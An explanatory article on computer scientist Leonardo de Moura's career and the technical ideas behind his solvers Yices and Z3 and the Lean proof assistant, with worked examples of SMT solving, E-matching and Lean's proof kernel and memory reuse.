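# Leonardo de Moura: his career and his work on Yices, Z3 and Lean

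## Studies in Rio de Janeiro and first solvers at SRI International

Leonardo de Moura is a computer scientist, trained in Brazil, who builds software that carries out or checks logical reasoning. Three of his systems have been widely used. Yices 1.0 and Z3 are solvers, which determine whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. The dates below come from de Moura's web page *About Me* and from an interview by Nicola Gigante, *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning* (2026).

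- Until 2006: SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California (SAL, ICS, Yices)
- 2006 to 2023: Microsoft Research (Z3 until 2013, then Lean)
- Since 2023: Amazon Web Services, as an applied scientist in automated reasoning
- Since August 2023, alongside the Amazon post: the Lean Focused Research Organization, a nonprofit that develops Lean

### Background

Programmers mostly look for errors by testing, which means running a program on some inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Testing doesn't show what happens on other inputs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do, on every input. Such a proof can take thousands of small, mostly dull steps, and much of the research in the field is about getting machines to do them.

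Static analysis derives facts about a program from its text, without running it. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, depend on it. For example, if the analysis shows that a variable always holds the value 4, the compiler can replace the variable with 4. Model checking starts from a description of a system as states and the moves between them, and searches the reachable states for one that violates the specification. In a protocol for two machines sharing a line, that state might be one where both transmit at once.

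Both techniques require answers to logical questions. A decision procedure is an algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question for every formula in some class, such as whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution. A SAT solver looks for true/false values that make a logical formula true. It works only with true and false, so to reason about a 32-bit number, it needs the number written as 32 separate bits. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a SAT solver with decision procedures for theories such as arithmetic or arrays, so it can handle numbers without splitting them into bits. In a proof assistant, such as SRI's PVS, people or programs write proofs that a computer checks step by step.

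Verification usually uses solvers to search for counterexamples. The user writes down how the program behaves, adds the claim that the specification fails, and asks the solver for values that make all of it true. Any such values describe a bug. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no bug of that kind exists.

### From compilers to solvers

De Moura did all his studies at PUC-Rio, the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. The Mathematics Genealogy Project records that he received a doctorate of science in 2000 under Carlos José Pereira de Lucena and Edward Hermann Haeusler, with the dissertation *A Framework for formal analysis and verification of programs*. De Moura described it to Gigante more narrowly, as a thesis on static analysis in compilers. The earliest item in his list *Publications* fits that description. It is a 1998 paper with Ira Baxter and three others on detecting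 duplicated code using abstract syntax trees, which compilers use to represent programs.

De Moura moved from static analysis to model checking during those years, when several papers were connecting the two fields. His first job was at SRI, where he started by working on its model checker. By his own account, he first learned about SAT solving, SMT solving and theorem provers there.

The model checker belonged to SAL, the Symbolic Analysis Laboratory. SAL is built around a language for describing transition systems, which specify a system's possible starting states and its possible steps. SRI International intended translators to convert models and programs from other languages into this language, so that many analysis tools could work from the same description.

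On his web page, de Moura calls himself the main architect of SAL, Yices 1.0, Z3 and Lean. However, *An Overview of SAL* (Bensalem, Ganesh et al., 2000), which presented the SAL framework, has twelve authors, and de Moura is not one of them. SRI had developed the language with Stanford, Berkeley and the French laboratory Verimag. De Moura is the first of seven authors on *SAL 2* (de Moura, Owre et al., 2004), which described the second version, but the names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who contributed most. The title of architect therefore fits the SAL 2 tools better than the underlying language.

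SAL 2 added four model checkers to the one in SAL 1. One of them, a bounded model checker, writes out a fixed number of steps of the system as a single formula and passes it to a SAT solver, which searches for a run that ends in a bad state. This works for systems with finitely many states, but many real systems have clocks or counters with no upper limit. For these, SAL 2 had an "infinite" bounded model checker that used decision procedures for arithmetic and other theories. A model checker of this kind cannot be faster than the solver it calls, which may be why so many of de Moura's SRI papers from 2002 onward, often written with Harald Rueß, are about solvers rather than models.

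Researchers at SRI had long worked on making decision procedures for different theories work together. Consider the constraints x ≤ y, y ≤ x and f(x) ≠ f(y), where f is an "uninterpreted" function, meaning that nothing is known about it except that equal inputs give equal outputs. A procedure for arithmetic finds the first two constraints consistent, and a procedure for functions finds the third consistent, but the three cannot all hold at once. In the method that Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen developed at Stanford, the two procedures stay separate and exchange equalities between the variables they share. The arithmetic procedure derives x = y, from which the function procedure derives f(x) = f(y), contradicting the third constraint. Robert Shostak's method, developed at SRI, works with theories whose equations a program can solve directly. It solves each equation, substitutes the solution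 everywhere, and rewrites every term into a standard form, so that equal terms become identical.

When de Moura arrived at SRI, its solver was ICS (Integrated Canonization and Solving), which was based on Shostak's method and named after the method's two operations. Bruno Dutertre, an SRI colleague who soon became de Moura's main collaborator on solvers, credits the 2002 version of ICS to Rueß and de Moura in his slides *The Nuts and Bolts of Yices* (2016). In the autumn of 2003 de Moura taught decision procedures at Stanford, in a course he lists as "Little Engines of Proof", a nickname for such procedures. Yices, the solver that followed ICS, used the rival Nelson-Oppen method.

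### How an SMT solver reaches an answer

Suppose an SMT solver like Yices is given three constraints on two numbers: x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2, and (y ≥ 2 or x ≤ 1). It first treats each inequality as a label that can be true or false: A for x + y ≤ 3, B for x ≥ 2, C for y ≥ 2 and D for x ≤ 1. The SAT part then has the formula "A and B and (C or D)", which is easy to make true.

A and B must be true, so the only choice is between C and D. Suppose the SAT part picks C. The arithmetic part then receives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2. The last two give x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts the first, so the arithmetic part reports that A, B and C conflict. The solver then adds the clause "not A, or not B, or not C" to the formula.

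With A and B fixed, the new clause makes C false, so D must be true. The arithmetic part then receives x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 and reports that B and D conflict, so the solver adds a second clause, "not B, or not D". No assignment of true and false now satisfies the formula, and the answer is "unsatisfiable". If the last inequality had been x ≤ 2, the second branch would have been consistent, and the solver could have returned x = 2, y = 0 as a solution.

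Most of the speed comes from the added clauses. In a verification problem, the same three inequalities might sit among a thousand others. If the arithmetic part only rejected the whole assignment, it would rule out one combination of a thousand truth values, and the SAT part might then propose another with the same contradiction. A clause that names only A, B and C rules out every combination in which those three occur together. De Moura and Rueß published *Lemmas on demand for satisfiability solvers* on this theme in 2002. Yices 1.0 followed a general design called DPLL(T), which came from another group. Nieuwenhuis and Oliveras describe it in *DPLL(T) with Exhaustive Theory Propagation and its Application to Difference Logic* as a general search engine into which a developer can plug a solver for any theory T.

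### Yices and the arithmetic solver of 2006

De Moura wrote the first Yices alone. His *System Description*, a one-page note for the 2005 solver competition, presents version 0.1 as a prototype whose search engine could not yet compete with the best SAT solvers. The solver produced a proof object for every deduction step, recording why the step was valid, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" came with a chain of lemmas ending in a main theorem. Yices still won two of the seven divisions and, according to SRI International's page *Yices*, came second in all the others. A second SRI entry, Simplics, won the division for linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Dutertre's slides credit Simplics to Dutertre alone, while *6 Years of SMT-COMP*, a history of the competition by Barrett, Deters, de Moura and colleagues, lists both Dutertre and de Moura as its submitters.

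Both programs used the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, in a way that suited an SMT solver badly. The method keeps a table of equations called the tableau. The programs added a row to the tableau whenever the SAT part asserted an inequality and removed the row when the SAT part retracted it, which happens very often in an SMT solver. Removing a row sometimes required a pivot first, which means solving one equation for a different variable and substituting the result into all the others.

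Dutertre and de Moura, in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, removed this traffic by fixing the tableau before the search starts. Each sum in the formula gets a name once and for all. In the example above, s = x + y becomes the only row, and every inequality turns into a bound on a single variable: s ≤ 3, x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2, x ≤ 1. In general the solver looks for values with

Ax = 0 and lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i,

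where the matrix A never changes during the search and only the bounds lᵢ and uᵢ do.

In the example, all variables start at 0. The bound x ≥ 2 raises x to 2, which also raises s to 2, still below its limit of 3. Then the SAT part picks y ≥ 2, so y rises to 2 and s to 4. To bring s back down, the solver would have to lower x or y, but both are already at their lower bounds. This proves that the bounds x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2 and s ≤ 3 conflict, and the solver sends them back as the explanation. Dutertre and de Moura showed that such explanations are minimal, meaning that if any one bound is removed, the rest no longer conflict. When a variable can move in the needed direction, the solver pivots and tries again. Bland's rule, a fixed rule for choosing variables, guarantees that the process ends.

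To backtrack, the solver restores the old bound on y from a stack and leaves the tableau unchanged. The last set of values that passed a check (x = 2, y = 0, s = 2) still satisfies the remaining bounds. The second branch doesn't need simplex, because the new upper bound x ≤ 1 is below the lower bound of 2.

Strict inequalities needed separate treatment because simplex handles only "less than or equal". If y ≥ 2 is false, for example, the solver has to assume y < 2. Dutertre and de Moura wrote this as y ≤ 2 − δ, where δ is an arbitrarily small positive quantity, and calculated with pairs made up of an ordinary number and a multiple of δ. If the solver finds a solution, δ can always be replaced by a small enough ordinary positive number. For whole-number problems, they added two established methods, branch-and-bound, which splits the problem, and cutting planes, which remove fractional solutions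 such as x = 1.5.

They tested a prototype against the entrants of the 2005 competition on 1,343 public benchmark problems, with a limit of one hour and one gigabyte of memory per problem. The prototype failed on 62 problems and ran for a total of 267,198 seconds (about three days), while the 2005 Yices failed on 229 and ran for 702,129 seconds (about eight days). MathSAT, the best of the outside solvers that attempted the whole set, failed on 234.

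Yices 1.0, which Dutertre and de Moura submitted in 2006, contained the new arithmetic solver, a better SAT engine and a more efficient form of Nelson-Oppen. The slides *Yices 1.0* (de Moura 2006) give an example with six shared variables in the terms f(x₁, x₂), f(x₃, x₄), g(x₅) and g(x₆). Six variables give fifteen possible equalities, but only three can affect whether two of these terms are equal, and Yices considered only those three.

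At SMT-COMP in August 2006, Yices 1.0 competed against eleven other solvers and took first place in all eleven divisions, sharing the win in two. In the division for arrays, functions and integer arithmetic, Yices scored 106 points out of 106, and the runner-up, Barcelogic from the Technical University of Catalonia, scored 94. Barcelogic had solved 102 problems but lost eight points for a single wrong answer. In another division, the two solvers tied on 102 points and Yices won on time, with 522 seconds against 2,524.

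De Moura was also one of the competition's organisers that year. SRI hosted the machines, and he wrote the scripts that distributed the work. In the message *SMT-COMP info*, de Moura (2006) told entrants that, as a precaution, the organisers would post their own solvers a day before the deadline, before the other participants sent in the numbers that determined the random choice of problems. Anyone could also rerun the contest, and the developers of the solver STP did so for the division where it had tied with Yices. In their rerun, STP took 1.05 seconds and Yices 1.77, on problems so easy that the official timing had recorded zero for both. Barrett and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to differences between the machines and let the tie stand.

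By 2013 the arithmetic solver from Yices 1.0 was the core of linear arithmetic in nearly every leading SMT solver, according to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, though it was slow on some problems because it chose pivots one at a time. Dutertre lists the faults of Yices 1.0 itself in *Yices 2.2*. Its type system, borrowed in part from PVS, was so expressive that no algorithm could always tell whether an input was well formed, and the solver's behaviour on badly formed input was "chaotic". Other programs could call it only through an awkward and incomplete interface, and it was slow on fixed-width machine numbers, which are common in software. SRI began a complete rewrite in 2007. De Moura had already left for Microsoft, which needed an SMT solver of its own and had hired him in 2006 to build it.

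## Z3 at Microsoft Research, 2006 to 2013

In 2006, program verifiers and test generators at Microsoft needed a fast solver. One of the verifiers checked programs in Spec#, a version of the programming language C# in which programmers wrote down what each procedure required and guaranteed. It translated the code and these statements into Boogie, a simpler language, and then into formulas for a solver to prove.

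The test generators used a method called dynamic symbolic execution. SAGE looked for security holes, and Pex tested programs for Microsoft's .NET platform. Suppose a program reads a number x, computes 2x + 1 and crashes if the result is 4,001. Random inputs will almost never cause the crash. A tool like SAGE runs the program once, say with x = 0, records that the condition 2x + 1 = 4,001 was false, and uses the solver to find an input that makes it true. The solver returns x = 2,000, and the next run crashes.

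Z3 had to handle different workloads from verifiers and SAGE. Verifiers sent it big, hard formulas, while SAGE sent thousands of small, easy ones and allowed less than five seconds for each, according to slides by de Moura and Bjorner.

De Moura built Z3 with Nikolaj Bjørner, who moved to Microsoft Research from another part of the company in 2006. Bjørner (2018) writes in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that he was at Stanford in the 1990s, then worked at a file-sharing startup, and then spent four years working on file replication for Windows. De Moura and Bjørner released the first version of Z3 in 2007. The first tools to use it were Spec#, SAGE and Pex (de Moura, Bjørner and Wintersteiger, 2016).

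De Moura and Bjørner wrote most of the early papers together, so their contributions are hard to separate. The source file for Z3's matching engine lists only de Moura as author (de Moura, 2007), but on a Microsoft profile page Bjørner describes the engine's indexing methods as joint work. He also says he first pushed for using candidate solutions to handle "for all" statements, a method that de Moura and others then "developed in substance". Christoph Wintersteiger, at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England, became the third main contributor, and Lev Nachmanson later wrote much of the newer arithmetic code.

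### How the parts fit together

De Moura and Bjørner presented Z3 in a four-page 2008 paper, *Z3: An Efficient SMT Solver*. The solver is built around a SAT solver and a core solver for equalities and uninterpreted functions. "Satellite" solvers handle arithmetic, arrays and bit-vectors, which are the fixed-width numbers that computers use, and a separate engine handles "for all" statements. The arithmetic solver uses the fixed-tableau method from Yices.

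An example adapted from the slides by de Moura and Bjorner needs three of these solvers:

j = i + 2 and f(read(write(a, i, 3), j − 2)) ≠ f(j − i + 1)

Here write(a, i, 3) is the array a with 3 stored at position i, and read returns the value at a given position. Arithmetic gives j − 2 = i and j − i + 1 = 3. By the rules for arrays, reading position i after storing 3 there gives 3. This leaves f(3) ≠ f(3), which the core solver rejects.

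Z3 also let other programs add constraints, request an answer, remove the latest constraints and continue from there. This suited test generators, which send long series of queries that differ in only one or two conditions.

### Guessing equalities from a candidate model

The Nelson-Oppen method, which Yices had used, depends on finding the equalities that follow from each theory's constraints, which can be slow for arithmetic. Sometimes no single equality follows even though at least one must hold. *Model-based Theory Combination* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2008) gives the example of three whole numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃, each either 0 or 1. At least two of them must be equal, but the constraints don't determine which. The solver MathSAT could handle this by having its SAT solver decide whether each pair of shared variables is equal, but a hundred shared variables would require 4,950 such decisions.

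Z3 starts from the candidate model, the concrete values that the arithmetic solver currently assigns to its variables. If two shared variables have the same value, Z3 tentatively assumes they are equal and backtracks if another solver finds a conflict. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ can each be only 0 or 1, the constraints also require f(x₁), f(x₂) and f(x₃) to be all different, and all three variables start at 0. Z3 first assumes x₁ = x₂. The core solver finds a conflict, because equal inputs give equal outputs, so Z3 backtracks and records x₁ ≠ x₂. The arithmetic solver then changes x₂ to 1. Since x₁ and x₃ are both still 0, Z3 assumes x₁ = x₃, which fails for the same reason, and the arithmetic solver changes x₃ to 1. Now x₂ and x₃ have the same value, and assuming they are equal fails too. All three variables must therefore differ, which is impossible with only two values, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable".

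The method relies on two conditions: wrong guesses must take little computation to undo, and few equalities must matter in practice. To avoid accidental matches, the arithmetic solver first makes values differ wherever the bounds allow. Over 1,604 test problems, Z3 guessed an average of 2.46 equalities per problem and never more than 57.

De Moura and Bjørner gave each solver ten minutes per problem. Z3 solved every problem in a total of 127 seconds. Yices 1.0.8 left 155 unsolved and took 31,236 seconds on the rest, and MathSAT, in its better configuration, left 95 unsolved. De Moura and Bjørner had added two artificial families of problems, one of them designed to expose the weakness of checking every pair, so the test set was not neutral. That family accounts for 53 of Yices's failures. A comparison between versions of Z3 is better evidence for the method itself. A version that checked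 every pair failed on 339 problems, though it lacked some optimisations that might have helped it.

In *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover*, Bjørner and de Moura call this use of candidate models the key insight behind Z3. They later applied it to arrays and to "for all" statements.

### E-matching

Program verifiers depend on "for all" statements, such as that a procedure leaves every object outside a given list unchanged, or that an array is sorted. No algorithm can settle every question that mixes such statements with arithmetic and uninterpreted functions. Z3 therefore replaces the variable in a "for all" statement with particular terms and passes the resulting instances to the ordinary solvers. There are usually infinitely many instances, and the difficulty is choosing the useful ones.

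Z3 chooses which instances of a quantified statement to create by using a pattern called a trigger, which the user attaches to the statement or Z3 selects automatically. When a term in the problem matches the trigger, Z3 creates the corresponding instance. The Stanford Pascal Verifier and the prover Simplify had introduced this technique. In *Efficient E-Matching for SMT Solvers*, de Moura and Bjørner (2007) made it fast enough for large verification problems.

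Take these three constraints, with f(g(x)) as the trigger of the first:

- for all x, f(g(x)) = x
- a = g(b)
- f(a) ≠ b

The terms in the last two lines are a, b, g(b) and f(a). None is written in the form f(g(...)), so a program that compares only spelling finds no match and cannot use the first line. E-matching also uses the equalities known so far. Since a equals g(b), it treats f(a) as f(g(b)), which matches the trigger with x = b. Z3 then adds the instance f(g(b)) = b, so f(a) = f(g(b)) = b, which contradicts the third line.

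A verification problem may contain thousands of triggers, and the set of known terms and equalities changes throughout the search. Z3 compiles each trigger into a short list of instructions, such as "check that the fourth argument equals b" or "look for a term equal to the second argument that starts with g". Triggers that begin with the same instructions share them in a "code tree", so Z3 runs them only once. When two terms become equal, Z3 uses an "inverted path index" to find the triggers that could newly match, and skips the others.

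The choice of trigger strongly affects how much work the solver does. De Moura and Bjørner's *Z3 - a Tutorial* gives an example from a type system: if x is a subtype of y, then "list of x" is a subtype of "list of y". If the trigger is "x is a subtype of y", each instance produces a new term that matches the trigger again, and the solver can create lists of lists forever. Triggers that don't loop can still produce many unnecessary instances. For a rule about subtracting sets from one another, eight nested subtractions led to 344 instances. A rewrite that controlled where the rule applied reduced the number to 29.

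### Polynomials and tactics

Simplex cannot handle non-linear constraints such as x² + y² < 1. In 2012 de Moura and Dejan Jovanović, then at New York University, published *Solving non-linear arithmetic*, a complete method for polynomial constraints over the real numbers. The standard method divides the whole space into regions in which no polynomial changes sign, and the number of regions grows enormously with the number of variables. Their solver instead chooses values one variable at a time and, when a choice fails, analyses only the polynomials involved in the failure. In the example above, if the solver tries x = 2, it finds that no y works, deduces that the same is true for every x above 1, and rules out all those values together.

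Around the same time, Z3 gained tactics, an idea from proof assistants. A tactic turns one goal into smaller goals and records how to build a proof of the original goal from proofs of the smaller ones. Users could chain tactics, try one if another failed, or repeat them. De Moura and Bjørner explain in their slides that an SMT solver combines many engines, and a computationally heavy one can dominate the search unless users can set their own strategy.

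### Uses

SAGE became part of Microsoft's internal security testing and caught thousands of defects, by de Moura's count in *Lean* (2025). *Applications and Challenges in Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, by de Moura and Bjørner, describes several more uses of Z3 from the years around Windows 7. With Windows 7, Microsoft shipped a version of its Static Driver Verifier that used Z3. The verifier had found hundreds of bugs in the company's own drivers, though de Moura and Bjørner don't separate those found with Z3 from earlier ones. A multi-year project verified "substantial portions" of Hyper-V, a layer of about 100,000 lines of code that lets one machine run several operating systems.

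In spring 2009 the two also connected Z3 to PREfix, a tool that had checked Microsoft's C and C++ code since 1999, and ran the combination on parts of Windows 7. One of the bugs it found was in code that counted buffers to reserve memory for them. The code checked at each step that the count was not too large, but it raised the count after the check, so the final increase went unchecked. The count multiplied by the buffer size could then exceed the largest 32-bit number and wrap round to a small one, and the program would reserve too little memory. A solver must model machine arithmetic exactly to find this bug, because ordinary integers never wrap round.

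Bjørner later applied Z3 to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Bjørner and Karthick Jayaraman built SecGuru, which checks firewall and routing rules. To compare two firewalls, such a tool can use Z3 to search for a message that one accepts and the other blocks. If none exists, Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", and the two firewalls behave identically. Bjørner reports that SecGuru and a related tool, RCDC, make more than five billion Z3 queries a day while checking hundreds of thousands of routers. When the engineer Andrew Helwer replaced a set of Azure firewalls, Z3 took less than a second to confirm that the new ones were as secure as the old, a check that Helwer estimated would otherwise have taken a computer millions of years.

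### Licence

At first, outsiders could download Z3 free for non-commercial use, but without its source code. Microsoft published the source code in October 2012, still for non-commercial use only. In March 2015 it moved Z3 to the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. SD Times covered Z3 in its news digest of 27 March 2015, which the encyclopedia article *Z3 Theorem Prover* cites.

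### Honours

De Moura shared every one of the awards for Z3 and SMT solving.

| Year | Award | Reason | Shared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Haifa Verification Conference award | Building and promoting the SMT research community | Clark Barrett, Silvio Ranise, Aaron Stump, Cesare Tinelli |
| 2014 | Most influential tool paper in the first 20 years of the TACAS conference | The 2008 paper on Z3 | Bjørner |
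| 2015 | ACM SIGPLAN Programming Languages Software Award | Z3 | Bjørner, Wintersteiger |
| 2017 | Skolem Award | The 2007 paper on E-matching | Bjørner |
| 2018 | ETAPS Test of Time Award | The 2008 paper on Z3 | Bjørner |
| 2019 | Herbrand Award | Contributions to the theory, implementation and application of SMT solving | Bjørner |
| 2021 | CAV Award | Pioneering contributions to the foundations of SMT | Bjørner and others |

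Published dates for two of the awards conflict. Bjørner's profile page dates the TACAS award to 2017, but the award covers the conference's first twenty years, which ran from 1995 to 2014. Some pages also misdate the Skolem Award. According to CADE's *Skolem Award*, the conference on automated deduction honours papers from ten years earlier, so a 2007 paper would receive the award in 2017.

Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, who was by then working with de Moura on Lean, nominated Z3 for the 2015 award. Avigad credited Z3's seemingly "supernatural abilities" to extensive experiments and deep theoretical understanding. In its citation, ETAPS (2018) also praised the tool's structure, which makes it relatively easy to extend.

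### Limits

De Moura considers Z3 a success at finding bugs but less suited to verifying whole programs, because the proofs were "brittle", meaning that a minor edit to the code could break them. One cause is E-matching, which can miss contradictions. For example, a problem might state that f(g(x)) = x for all x, with the trigger f(g(x)), and that g(a) = c, g(b) = c and a ≠ b. Since g(a) and g(b) are equal, f(g(a)) and f(g(b)) are equal too, so a = b, which contradicts a ≠ b. E-matching misses this because the other constraints don't contain f, so nothing matches the trigger.

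Now suppose the programmer adds a line that mentions f(c). Since c equals both g(a) and g(b), the trigger matches twice and the proof succeeds. If someone later deletes that line as redundant, the proof fails again, even though the line stated no fact that the proof needed. In a large program, it is hard to tell which terms a proof depends on.

De Moura and Bjørner's answer is partly to choose better triggers. With g(x) as the trigger, Z3 finds this contradiction without any mention of f(c), but it generates more instances elsewhere. They call programming with triggers "both an art and a craft" and point users to the Axiom Profiler, a tool that traces which instances caused which others. Z3 can also work without triggers by using model-based quantifier instantiation. It tests the current candidate model against each "for all" statement and, if the model fails, adds an instance that rules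 it out. In the example, any candidate has to give f(c) a single value, which cannot equal both a and b, so the test fails and Z3 adds the missing instances. In 2009 Yeting Ge and de Moura described classes of formulas for which these instances are enough. Verification problems often fall outside those classes, so the brittleness remains for many users.

De Moura also notes that users still find wrong answers in Z3 after nearly two decades. The dangerous error is a false "unsatisfiable", because a verifier then reports a faulty program as correct. According to Bjørner's profile page, a new core has been under development since September 2020 to replace the one in use since 2010. Outside researchers, according to the same page, have built powerful fuzzers, which generate large numbers of formulas to provoke errors in solvers. Fuzzing, like any testing, cannot show that no wrong answers are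 left.

De Moura stopped working on Z3 in 2013 to start Lean, in which a small program checks every finished proof. Bjørner continued to work on Z3 and was still updating its *RELEASE NOTES* in October 2025. He and Nachmanson have also written a new arithmetic solver and an interface that lets users connect their own solvers, and they describe both in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*.

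## Lean at Microsoft Research, 2013 to 2023

With Lean, de Moura wanted to combine automated provers such as Z3 with proof assistants. Users of automated provers have to trust a large and heavily optimised program, while people using proof assistants have to write most of the steps themselves. In *The Lean Theorem Prover (system description)* (2015), de Moura, Kong and colleagues set out a plan to put automated tools inside a proof assistant and have them produce complete proofs that a small program could check.

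Lean was originally meant for checking software. It began as a library for automating proofs in other systems, including the program verifier Dafny and the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle, according to *Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language* (de Moura, 2022). De Moura also hoped to make proofs less brittle than Z3's. When Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University asked about the name in July 2013, de Moura answered that he wanted the system to be "smaller and simpler than Z3" (*The Making of Lean*, de Moura, 2025). He began coding that autumn with Soonho Kong, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon.

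### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Most programming languages give every expression a type. The expression 3, for example, has the type "natural number". In Lean a statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression, or "term", of that type. A proof of "p and q" is a pair made of a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A function that takes a pair and swaps its parts therefore proves "if p and q, then q and p". Lean checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type, much as a compiler checks a program.

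Types in Lean can also depend on values. "List of length n" is a different type for each n, so a function that combines two lists item by item can require equal lengths and doesn't have to handle one list running out first. Mathematicians need this too. The integers modulo N form a different number system for each N, and Avigad complained that in proof assistants with simpler types, a general theorem about rings would not apply to the integers modulo N, whatever the user tried.

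Some equations hold just by computation. Lean defines a natural number as either 0 or the successor S(m) of another natural number m, and defines addition by two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

The statement n + 0 = n is the first rule, so its proof is the single word "rfl", short for reflexivity, which proves that a thing equals itself. Lean computes the left side and gets n, which is the same as the right side.

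"rfl" fails to prove 0 + n = n, although the statement looks just as obvious. The rules depend on whether the second number is 0 or a successor, and here it is an unknown n, so the computation cannot start. The proof needs induction. If n is 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. Suppose that 0 + m = m for some m. The second rule then gives 0 + S(m) = S(0 + m), which equals S(m) by the assumption. These two cases cover every natural number, since each is either 0 or a successor. Lean generates an induction principle when the natural numbers are defined, and the finished proof is a term that applies this principle to the two cases.

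Few people write such terms by hand. Most use tactics, which in Lean build the term piece by piece. At first the proof of 0 + n = n is one hole whose type is the statement. The tactic "induction" fills it with the induction principle and leaves two smaller holes, one for each case. A simplifying tactic can then fill both by rewriting with the rules and the assumption.

When no holes remain, Lean passes the term to the kernel, the small part of the system that checks finished proofs. A tactic can be as complicated as an SMT solver and can contain errors, but if it builds a faulty term, a correct kernel rejects it. In 2015 the main layer of the kernel had about 6,000 lines of C++. Another 700 lines handled types such as the natural numbers, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. De Moura and his colleagues kept the kernel small partly by having Lean translate recursive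 definitions into simpler terms before the kernel checked them, which Coq did not do. They also wanted other people to be able to write independent checkers.

### From the prototype to Lean 3

The first version, 0.1, came out in June 2014. De Moura told Gigante that it was a prototype for learning the basics of type theory, and in his own history he calls it "a piece of crap". Avigad had managed to prove with it that there are infinitely many primes. But the kernel had no built-in way to define types like the natural numbers, which made even simple structures such as pairs very awkward to build.

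Lean 2 added such definitions. De Moura's first paper about it was rejected, his first rejection in more than ten years, and one reviewer asked why anyone needed another proof assistant. In 2015 the CADE conference accepted a system description by de Moura, Kong, Avigad, Floris van Doorn and Jakob von Raumer. Users at Carnegie Mellon were already formalising category theory and abstract algebra in Lean. The university taught the first Lean course that January, from lecture notes that Avigad, de Moura and Kong wrote as they went along. The notes grew into the standard textbook, now *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* by Avigad, de Moura and colleagues.

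Lean 2 had perhaps thirty users, by de Moura's count. Its main weakness was its tactics. Adam Chlipala, a verification researcher at MIT, told de Moura that Lean needed "a real tactic framework".

For Lean 3, released in January 2017, de Moura added an interpreter so that users could write tactics in Lean itself. To extend earlier proof assistants, users often had to learn the language the developers had written them in. Lean 3 users wrote equation solvers, decision procedures and linters (programs that warn about common mistakes). By 2022 such extensions made up about 5% of Mathlib, the mathematical library that users were building.

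De Moura also dropped homotopy type theory, an alternative foundation for mathematics that Lean 2 had supported. Keeping it would have meant developing almost two systems when he was the only person working full-time on Lean. Van Doorn maintained Lean 2 for its remaining users until 2018.

The success of user-written tactics exposed the limits of Lean 3. Its interpreter was slow, so tactics written in Lean could not compete with similar ones in C++ or OCaml. Users also could not change much of the system without editing its C++ code, as de Moura and Ullrich explain in *The Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language (System Description)*. The simplifier scaled badly, partly because Lean 3 kept rebuilding its set of rewriting rules. In de Moura's synthetic test with 3,000 rules, Lean 3 took 26.9 seconds and Lean 4 took 1.15.

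### Sebastian Ullrich and Lean 4

De Moura responded by rewriting Lean in Lean, starting in 2018 with Sebastian Ullrich. Ullrich had come to Carnegie Mellon from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology as a visiting master's student of Avigad's, and had contributed his first code to Lean in May 2015. Lean 4 was mostly a two-person project for its first three years, and Ullrich wrote his doctoral thesis on it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* exaggerates when it says that Ullrich was for several years the only person besides de Moura adding code to Lean, since de Moura's own history also credits Gabriel Ebner and Daniel Selsam with work on Lean 3.

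To make Lean 4 able to compile itself, de Moura and Ullrich cut the language down to what that required and moved more and more of the system into it. Lean 4 first compiled itself in October 2020. By then the parser, the tactics and the elaborator, which fills in details that users leave out, were all written in Lean, but much of the code generator was still in C++.

Together they designed a "hygienic" macro system for new notation. A macro translates notation into ordinary Lean code. If that code uses a temporary variable called x and the user's formula also contains an x, Lean 3 could treat the two as the same variable, while Lean 4 automatically keeps them separate.

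### Updating data in place

Lean is a purely functional language, so a function cannot change the data it receives and can only return new data. This makes programs easier to reason about, because a value never changes once it is created, but it can also make them slow. For example, adding 1 to every number in a list of a million means building a second list of the same length, even if the program never uses the first one again. Tactics and compilers do this kind of work constantly, because they repeatedly transform large formulas.

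In *Counting Immutable Beans* (2019), Ullrich and de Moura avoided much of the copying by using reference counting, a memory-management method from 1960. Each piece of data carries a count of the references to it, and the program frees the memory when the count reaches zero. Designers of functional languages had mostly rejected the method because updating the counts takes time. Ullrich and de Moura noticed that the count also shows when data can be changed safely. If the count is 1, no other part of the program can see the data, so the program can overwrite it and still behave as if it had made a copy.

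They expected this to happen often, because a program frequently discards an object just before creating another of the same kind. They called this idea the "resurrection hypothesis".

Take the function "map", which applies a function f to every item of a list. Each cell of the list holds an item and a reference to the rest. Suppose that the program has the only reference to the list. The compiled code handles the first cell as follows:

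1. It reads the item and the rest of the list. The rest now has a count of 2, because both the cell and the running function refer to it.
2. An instruction called "reset" finds that the cell's own count is 1. It removes the cell's references to its contents but keeps the memory. The count of the rest falls back to 1.
3. The code applies f to the item and calls "map" on the rest. Since the rest has a count of 1, the same thing happens to the next cell.
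4. An instruction called "reuse" writes the new item and the new rest into the old cell.

The code changes the whole list without allocating new memory. If another part of the program also refers to the list, "reset" finds a higher count and "reuse" allocates a new cell instead, so the old list stays unchanged for that other part. The order of the steps matters because if the code kept the old cell intact until step 4, the rest of the list would still have a count of 2 during step 3, and only the first cell could be reused.

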